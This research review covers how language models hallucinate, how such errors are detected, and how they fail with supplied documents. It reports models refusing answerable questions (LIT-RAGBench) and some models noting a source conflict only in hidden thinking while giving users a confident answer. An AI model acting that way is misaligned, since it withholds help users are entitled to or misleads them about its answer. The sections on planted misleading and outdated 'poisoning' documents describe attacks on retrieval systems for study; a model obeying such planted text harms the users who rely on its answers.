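Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. When a model dated a television service's launch to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported uncertainty.

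The researchers designed it for arbitrary errors, which change with details such as the random seed, and they acknowledge that it doesn't catch errors a model has learned consistently from its training data. This is also why agreement between answers did little to help detect outdated facts.

### Looking for errors in the activations

A model's activations might show that an answer is wrong even when the model gives the same answer every time. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent in an older Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the latent activated on statements about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

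In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They found that the probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the chat version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

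A probe at the end of the question, before the model had generated any answer, reached 0.76, so probes are probably detecting partly how hard the question is for the model. A simple score based on the least likely token in the answer reached 0.75. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, that score reached 0.79, close to the probe's 0.83.

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the simple probability score. When they did, the two tasks were usually similar, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several signals of correctness tied to particular skills, rather than a single signal for truth.

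*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) disputes this. Probes trained on many different datasets at once worked on tasks they had not seen, which the paper takes as evidence of a shared representation of truth. Larger models may also represent truth more consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked for all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. However, negating a sentence is a much smaller change than moving from trivia to mathematics, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement.

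More recent work also finds that detectors transfer poorly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject area don't generalise to others. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect claims that a supplied text doesn't support, and tested them on a second dataset. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, even though the training data included summaries. A company therefore has to test a probe on the task the probe will monitor.

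Probes that detect errors do not necessarily show how to correct them. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes found directions associated with errors in models with up to 7 billion weights, but steering along those directions corrected none of the errors. The probes may have picked up something that accompanies errors, such as a confident style, rather than their cause. The paper leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

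Probes also have trouble with consistent errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained probes to predict the pattern of answers. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions where the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where it mostly repeated one wrong answer.

### Wrong answers given with high certainty

A model may make an error consistently because it learned something false. To exclude that explanation, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors about facts the model could state. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then put a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, a student called Bob tries to pass a difficult test.

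These introductions caused some errors. In 10% to 40% of them, depending on the model and how certainty was measured, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The measures included semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token. The two introductions also led to highly certain errors on the same questions far more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with such an error under either introduction had one under both, compared with about 4% for random selections of errors.

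The story about Bob is a questionable test because it says that he needs only half the marks and that guessing is better than leaving a blank, so a model that gives a wrong answer may be imitating a mediocre student. But the child's request contains no such hint, and it also produced confident errors.

Post-training made the model more certain of its wrong answers. In base Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors after the child's request had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the chat version, about 20% were above 0.9. Larger size didn't reduce certainty either. The certainty of Gemma 2 27B's errors was the same as the 9B version's, or slightly higher. *HALT* (2026) also found little benefit from size, using a different method. It trained error detectors on the token probabilities of eight models, and the detectors' F1 score was 0.67 for an 8B Llama model and 0.66 for a 70B one.

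A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models really had the facts in question by adjusting their activations, which should correct more errors about facts they had than about facts they lacked. The adjustment reduced the first kind by up to 22% and the second by less than 8%. Highly certain errors made up 9% to 43% of the cases where the model had the right answer. Existing methods often miss these errors, and a probe trained specifically to catch them did only 1% to 5% better than general methods.

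### Errors that rewording does and does not repair

Kim and colleagues' October 2026 study also covers errors about facts that a model can state elsewhere. It calls these errors "semantic illusions", which some rewording corrects, and uses "confabulations" for errors that no rewording corrects. Although Yarin Gal worked on both papers, Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for answers that vary arbitrarily, many of which would be semantic illusions in Kim and colleagues' study.

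A semantic illusion is weaker evidence of knowledge than six right answers out of six. Of the two models tested, Gemma 3 12B answered the typical one correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama 3.1 8B in only 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, 30 independent guesses have a 79% chance of including at least one right answer.

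Confabulations and semantic illusions seem to differ in how often the model expresses uncertainty. Inviting the models to reply "I don't know" turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty, but the share of semantic illusions hardly changed (62% without the invitation, 64% with it).

The invitation may still affect semantic illusions. Right answers are checked for first when labelling, so a question remains a semantic illusion even if the model answers "I don't know" to most versions of it. The results show that these models can often express doubt about facts they never produce, but they don't show how often the models do so about facts they produce only sometimes.

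The confabulations that remained after the invitation were hard to detect. Seven methods based on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions, though results varied widely between methods. Methods that used the model's activations did best on confabulations, while those that relied on its stated uncertainty did worst. The activation methods also detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the model's wording lacks.

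Confabulations were even harder to correct. Only methods that added outside information fixed a substantial share, about 20%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the success of these methods depends on whether the added information contains the fact the model is missing.

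## Why do models go wrong when they have been given a source?

A document can supply a fact that a model never learned or can't recall, but the model's answer may still be false or unsupported. If a user asks about the museum and attaches a web page, four things can go wrong.

| Failure | The page | The answer | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory overrides the document | Names Brandt as director | Adams | No | No |
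| Memory or invention fills a gap | Omits the founding year | Some year | No | Possibly |
| The model misreads the document | Names Brandt as director and Adams as a former one | Adams | No | No |
| The model follows a document that is wrong | An old copy that names Adams as director | Adams | Yes | No |

"Adams" appears in three rows, so the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. In the last row the answer is grounded but false, so software that only compares answers with the page will find no error. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* that right answers can be just as ambiguous ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation). If a retrieved page claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the model answers "no", it may have detected the error or ignored the page.

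### When does memory override the document?

Here, a knowledge conflict means a disagreement between a model's weights and its context, not between two stored facts as in the earlier example of office-holders. Early experiments on such conflicts gave very different results. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), when Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one, seven models still gave their remembered answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead supplied fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. *ClashEval* (2024) measured how the outcome varied with the quality of the evidence.

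Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, since a simple swap leaves details in the passage that still fit the original answer. In an example from Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a passage about the singer Tami Lynn becomes one about "Anne Archer" but keeps Lynn's year and place of birth. The early experiments also used models from different years, which could explain part of the gap.

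*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested the effect of coherence on 31 open models, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

Larger models more often gave the answer they had learned in training, partly because they had learned more of the answers. Some of the smaller models couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so when they repeated the false statement, they had no stored answer to override it.

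The wording of the prompt had such a large effect on whether models answered from the prompt or from memory that it makes little sense to call a model stubborn or compliant in general. Ending the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of the question changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by as much as 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues also put a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With that paragraph added, Pythia 2.8B took 93% of its answers from the prompt, up from 29%, but the share fell by up to 39 percentage points in the Ministral family.

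Current commercial models usually follow a single false statement. Jeripity Venkata put one sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before each of 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model answered the question first and the user then presented the same sentence as a new source that contradicted the answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

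In the second version, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was famous. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the questions about the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 53.8% of those about the most-visited ones. It may have been unable to answer many of the obscure questions on its own, and in those cases following the sentence is reasonable. The task also made a large difference. Models followed the sentence nearly every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

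Models may be harder to correct on facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, reports that documents persuaded models least on changeable facts, and that changeability predicted this better than fame did. This is a problem for anyone who supplies a document to correct an outdated answer. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. A film's entry can be edited often even though who directed it doesn't change, so the keynote's result is more relevant to facts that do change, such as who directs a museum.

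Users often can't tell when a document conflicts with what the model remembers. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models usually gave the document's answer, most often without mentioning a disagreement. GPT and Claude models kept their remembered answer more often than the others. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their thinking than in the explanation they gave the user, so the user could get a confident answer with no sign of the conflict.

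### Copying and recall inside the network

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and stores much of the model's knowledge. When a document conflicts with what the model learned in training, the output depends partly on which of these components' contributions are stronger.

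*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can copy a pattern. Suppose the page contains "Director Brandt" and the model has just generated "Director". The first head has already marked "Brandt" as the word that followed "Director". The second head finds that mark and makes "Brandt" more likely to come next. At the same time, associations learned in training may make "Adams" more likely.

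*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some attention heads carry remembered answers and others carry answers from the context. Removing the context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0%, and removing the memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%.

This division of roles among heads is less fixed than it seemed. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, identified the four heads in a small Gemma model that most affected its choice after a bare false statement. When a coherent passage replaced the statement, two of the four had the opposite effect. Under a coherent false passage, the right answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing three heads at once raised this to 0.24, but changing ten raised it only to 0.14. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that heads thought to suppress false statements suppress copying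 in general, including copying of true statements.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) explains why models usually follow the text in their context when it conflicts with what they remember. When a model processes a name, its early feed-forward layers normally add stored facts about that name to the activations. The researchers blocked the attention heads that carried information from the conflicting text to the name, and the remembered answer became much more likely. Most of this change disappeared when they reset the feed-forward layers' output to what it had been before the block. The conflicting text therefore seems to weaken recall itself, rather than just adding a stronger competing signal.

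The same explanation accounts for a surprising result with pictures. Paraselli and colleagues tested models that read both text and images. If the prompt contains a photograph of a building instead of its name, the model needs more layers to identify the building, and by then the conflicting text can no longer weaken recall. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B kept its remembered answer in 2% of cases if the prompt named the building and in 83% if it showed a picture. The 27-billion-weight version's results differed only slightly between names and pictures.

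Experiments on three models with 1 to 2 billion weights suggest that copying from the prompt is easier to start than to stop. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) placed a false answer in sentences that were relevant to the question and in sentences that weren't, and calculated the average difference in the model's activations between the two. Adding 30 times this difference brought back Gemma 2 2B's remembered answer for up to 66% of the questions in one test, but it worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the output less fluent. Subtracting just three times the difference induced copying, and this worked at several places in the prompt.

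### When the document does not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate errors in using a document from errors that occur because the document lacks the answer. They define a question Q and a context C as having sufficient context if and only if

there is an answer A′ that is plausible for Q, given the information in C.

For example, a page about Bob's mother is insufficient for answering where Bob was born if it gives only her birthplace. It is sufficient if it also states that all her children were born in New York. The definition doesn't require A′ to be true, so an old page that names Adams is sufficient for the question about the museum's director.

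Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the contexts, after it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then compared how often models abstained with and without retrieved documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Part of the decline is welcome, because the documents helped the models answer more questions correctly. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient and they should have abstained. The researchers suggest that simply having a document may make a model more confident.

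Models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions that had insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the models had already stored most of these answers. In other cases, the model guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question or combined part of an answer in the document with stored information. These answers are often true but ungrounded, like the correct founding year in museum answer (d).

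Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, so a rule that made them abstain in every such case would lose those right answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a label for whether the context was sufficient with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share it got right by 2% to 10%.

Clear instructions may help more than a larger model. Setiawan told three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, then replaced the useful passages with related ones that lacked the answer. The models answered at most 3% of the questions. They also had to mark each response as "answer" or "abstain", which probably made abstaining easier. Joren and colleagues had tested larger models, but with a basic prompt to reason step by step.

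A cautious model can also decline to answer when the document contains the answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the answerable questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 21.3%.

Models may be more likely to fill gaps in a source from memory when the subject is familiar. *MemoReason* (2026) compared documents about real facts with matching fictitious ones. Models seemed somewhat more likely to answer an unanswerable question when the facts were real, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

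### When the model misreads the document

Models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, usually more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues found that some of these errors occurred because the model failed to combine several pieces of information or do the necessary arithmetic. The summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" contained a similar mistake. Other apparent errors arose because the document disagreed with the benchmark's answer key. In many cases, the researchers couldn't determine the cause.

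Misreading is hard to separate from interference by memory. When *MemoReason* changed the answers in its documents, reading accuracy fell in all nine models, significantly in six. The models may have given the original answers from memory, but the unfamiliar combinations of names and facts could also have been harder to process.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of such errors in the activations of Llama 2 7B. They compared faulty responses, in which people had marked claims that the source document contradicted or did not support, with responses that had no such claims. The documents were accurate and relevant. For each attention head, the team measured how similar the activations for the generated text were to those for the parts of the document that the head attended to most. The similarity was lower in the faulty responses for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads.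 The later feed-forward layers also changed the model's predictions more in the faulty responses.

The researchers then disturbed the heads that copy text and amplified the feed-forward layers linked to errors. Each change reduced the likelihood of accurate responses more than the same change to other heads or layers did. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right part of the document, but the model lost this information as it generated the response. If that is right, pointing the model to the relevant sentence won't always prevent the error.

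### When the document is wrong

The small models in Setiawan's experiment almost always abstained when the answer was missing, but not when a passage contained a false answer. Given the same instruction to abstain, they answered 41.6% of the questions when one of the retrieved passages was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right. Asking the models to reason about the evidence before answering made little difference.

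The model was told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, but a false passage can contain enough information to answer the question. Setiawan also tried withholding the model's answer when it differed from the one the model gave without any documents. This lowered the rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. The check can't catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer without documents.

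Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions from TruthfulQA, each with the most common misconception about it as the only retrieved text. The model answered 15.0% correctly. This is a deliberate worst case, since a real search would often return better pages as well. They also didn't test these questions without context, so the figure doesn't show how many answers the misconceptions changed.

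Prompts that told the model to look for conflicts worked better. On 2,250 questions with altered passages, an ordinary prompt gave 63.0% accuracy. Telling the model to override the passage when it contradicted established facts raised this to 73.5%. In a longer procedure, the model stated the passage's answer and its own, compared them, identified the disputed claim and then decided. This reached 78.1% but cut accuracy on unaltered passages from 84.9% to 67.2%, so it would be a poor default for a search system whose pages are mostly right. Gemini had also generated the altered passages, which may have affected its scores.

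The model's answer may not depend on the comparison it writes out. Chen and colleagues inserted into the reasoning a statement that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed. The longer procedure had improved the Claude models' accuracy by 2 to 5 points, but apparently not because their final answers depended on the written steps.

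### Documents that used to be right

A genuine document can mislead a model if it is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) call this "stale-document poisoning" in their paper of that name. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One concerns the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to government agencies until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

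Each case has a question, a current answer, an outdated answer and a short document supporting each. The researchers first ask the question without a document, then keep only the questions that the model gets right. The poisoning rate is

P = questions the model gets wrong after seeing the outdated document / questions it got right without a document.

This excludes errors that the model would have made anyway. Unclear answers count as wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched human judges' labels in 92.5% of 200 cases.

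The results depend heavily on whether the prompt included the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation".

| Test | Result | Told to follow the document? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated medical documents, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% and 37% of right answers lost | No |
| The same questions and models | 66% and 75% of right answers lost | Yes |
| Outdated documents in all four fields, four open models | 17% to 91% of right answers lost | Yes |
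| Current medical documents, six open models | 97% to 100% of wrong answers corrected | Yes |
| Outdated medical documents, GPT-5.5 | 74 of 83 right answers lost | Not stated |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the instruction changed. For each model, adding the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. The samples were small, with 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen. Without the instruction, the outdated documents in the other three fields changed 15% to 17% of Llama's right answers and 29% to 44% of Qwen's.

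The models used current documents almost perfectly, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude from this that the models can use evidence but don't judge whether it still applies. However, a model that simply obeyed the instruction would accept both current and outdated documents. The prompt for the broader tests also falsely introduced the outdated advice as the "most current" documentation. These results therefore measure what happens when a company tells its model to trust a search system that returns old pages. The results without the instruction are better evidence about a user who merely attaches an old page.

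Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions in each field correctly, so knowing the right answer did little to protect it in medicine. It lost far fewer right answers in the other fields: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't specify which prompt it received, but their other comparisons across the four fields used the instruction to follow the document, so this one may have too.

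The researchers also tested whether models could tell when a document had expired. For 50 of the cases, they kept the old document, the question and the answer options the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. One date fell while the advice was still valid and the other after it had changed. They then calculated

G = share of old answers while the advice was valid − share of old answers after it had changed.

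A model that always switched at the right time would score 100 percentage points, and one that ignored the date would score 0. Two further versions of the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. None of the prompts in this comparison told the model to follow the document.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
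|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The larger models could use an end date almost perfectly, but the date of the question alone had little effect. They may have lacked the necessary information rather than the ability to reason about time. If the prompt gives only the dates of the document and the question, the model has to recall when the advice changed, which it may never have learned. With an end date, it only has to compare two dates. Some of the attention heads involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, which fits this explanation. An old museum page would probably be much less misleading if it stated that Adams was director until March 2026.

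A model that can flag a document as possibly outdated may still be misled by it. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also labelled 39 of the 87 current ones that way, so the result partly reflects a general tendency to call documents superseded. When it was told to follow the outdated documents, 35 of its 53 right answers still became wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B labelled most of the outdated documents "uncertain", and 36 of its 49 right answers on those became wrong.

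A search system can avoid some of these errors by ranking newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in law and medicine with Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o, using collections that held one current and two outdated documents for each question. The new ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but made little difference when they were missing. When the dates were wrong, the system never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

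## How often do current models hallucinate?

Publishers use different denominators to calculate hallucination rates. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions without being given any documents. Model A answers 60 correctly and 38 incorrectly, and declines 2. Model B answers 50 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 40.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 38% | 10% |
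| Questions attempted | 39% | 17% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 95% | 20% |

Any of these three rates could appear in a headline as the hallucination rate. The first is the chance that a user who asks one question gets a false answer. The second is the chance that an answer is false, given that the model answers. The third is the chance that the model gives a false answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one, and it can be high even if false answers are rare. For example, a model that gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 gives fewer false answers than model B, but its third rate is 80% (8 out of 10).

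For long replies, researchers can also measure the share of claims that are wrong or the share of replies that contain a wrong claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the time of GPT-5's release in 2025, gives both. For the older model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of replies contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5 with thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. GPT-5's replies averaged 7.2 correct claims, so a 4.5% error rate means about one wrong claim for every three replies. Since fewer than one reply in twenty contained a major error, most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few replies.

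### Answers from memory

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual recall benchmark that gives credit for abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six domains, including law, health, business and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions. Models answer in their own words, without tools, and get one attempt at each question, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

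Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate" of the third kind in the table above. It also gives each model a net score from −100 to 100, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declined questions count as zero. As of December 2026, the leader is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, with 79% right and a net score of 67.

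Subtracting one figure from the other shows that Fable 5.2, the model with the best net score, answered 12% of the questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered another 9%. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly, so Fable 5.2's rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, give or take a few points for rounding.

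Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This means Argon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrong, a third of Fable's share. But Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it got at most about two thirds of the questions right. Argon may suit someone who can look up the questions it declines to answer, while someone with no other source would get more right answers from Fable.

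LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion weights, so it can probably recall few of the facts in the test. Its rate is low because it declines to answer nearly all the other questions or answers them only partially.

Scores on the benchmark have risen quickly. When it started in November 2025, the best models gave right answers "only marginally more often than incorrect ones" (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google released Gemini 3 Pro a few days later, and it took the lead with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero. By late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 points, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 67.

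Easier questions don't explain the rise. The October update removed questions that most models had learned to answer or that were already public, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new set, with a median drop of 0.6. The company keeps most questions private so that developers can't train on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by an average of 0.2 points. A wider gap in future would suggest that developers had trained on the public questions.

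Kalai and colleagues complained that the benchmarks companies compete on give no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis now gives some credit for it in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the overall score, and the share of missed questions on which a model gave no false answer counts for 5%. On these two measures together, model B from the example would earn 9.0 points and model A 6.3, although A gets more questions right.

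Under this formula, a very accurate model can lose points by improving. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but the 12% it answered wrong would now be 12 out of 20 misses instead of 12 out of 21. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and the combined contribution would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00 points.

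### Long conversations, with and without search

People often ask models for long answers with sources and then ask follow-up questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every request tells the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

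For the first three subjects, software splits the replies into single claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDF files. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist as cited or does not support it. Because this includes true claims with the wrong citation, these rates are not shares of false statements. For programming, the judge checks each reply as a whole and flags it if it contains at least one invented package, import or function.

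The table shows the results, in percent, for the two models tested both ways. The average covers four subjects, three measured by the share of claims and the fourth by the share of whole replies.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
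| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. The rate rose for GPT-5.2's legal answers and Claude's programming answers, but both increases are small enough to be chance, since each legal figure comes from at most 1,500 claims and each programming figure from 600 replies. Even with search, about three in ten claims from the better of the two models lacked proper support.

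With search, most of the remaining errors are claims that the cited source does not support. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content errors fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model could then cite a real paper after reading little more than its title and summary. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, which may explain why Claude's claims matched their sources better.

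Hallucination rates generally rose as a conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. But in programming the rate fell, perhaps because users start with broad requests, such as "build X", and move on to narrower ones, such as fixing one function.

Thinking reduced hallucination in some models, but more thinking did not reliably reduce it further. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% without thinking, then 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. With more effort, both models cited more sources and made more claims, so a reader had more to check.

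All these models date from 2025, and the large gains on AA-Omniscience since then suggest that current ones would do better. They may not, though, because a model that recalls more facts doesn't necessarily represent its sources more accurately.

### Invented names, recent events and missing values

A single score mixes questions that a model fails for different reasons. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, a study from September 2026, tested four situations separately, with 750 questions for each:

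- The question is about an invented person, place, organisation, concept or work.
- The question is about an event after the model's knowledge cutoff.
- The question is about a real but very obscure fact.
- The model reads a document in which "[REDACTED]" replaces the value that the question asks for.

The first and last cases have no right answer. The researchers ran 14 models in August 2026 without search or thinking, and recorded whether each reply declined to answer, hedged, or gave an unhedged answer that was right or wrong. The table shows six of the models, with shares calculated from the published scores.

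| Model | Declined or hedged | Right | Wrong | Wrong as a share of unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 73.7% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.1% | 2.7% | 11.1% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 85.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 32.3% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 9.0% | 54.4% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.0% | 8.9% | 63.1% | 88% |

The ranking here also depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of unhedged answers. Claude 5 Sonnet gave more wrong answers than two smaller Claude models, one of them from 2024, but its unhedged answers were right more often. It answers more questions and is better at choosing which ones to answer. GPT-5.4-mini is more recent than GPT-4o but gave more wrong answers (63.1% against 49.7%), so newer models were not always more cautious about answering.

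The four Claude models in the study took the top four places in a combined score weighted 45% for avoiding unhedged falsehoods, 30% for declining or hedging and 25% for calibration. This ranking fits the earlier finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, though the study can't show whether the same mechanism is at work. Calibration varied widely between models. When Claude 5 Sonnet gave an unhedged answer, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points. For the open model Gemma 4 31B, the difference was 74 points.

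Obscure facts were the hardest of the four kinds of question, with an average score of 0.395. The models' scores varied most on questions about invented names, from 0.106 to 0.932. Fan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a side experiment with 350 short questions. Models declined to answer more often when an artwork or paper was wholly invented than when it was real but little known. This fits earlier evidence that a familiar name can keep a model from declining.

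Models that did well on invented names also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Their scores on documents with a missing value showed no clear relation to their scores on the other three tests. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented names and first on the documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented names and eleventh on the documents. With only 14 models, the comparison could have missed a real relation, but these reversals are large enough to make a test of memory a poor guide to how a model will handle a missing value in a document.

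When Şenol and colleagues put the missing values back, nearly all the models found them nearly every time, so the models could read the documents well enough. Noticing that a value is missing may even be easier in this test than in everyday use, because "[REDACTED]" marks where the answer should be, while a museum's web page that omits the founding year has no such mark.

The study rejected any reply for which the provider reported thinking and dropped a model whose thinking could not be switched off, so it excludes the way most people now use the leading models. Its figures are best used to compare how models behave on different kinds of question, not to estimate current error rates for the best assistants.

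### Answers from a supplied text

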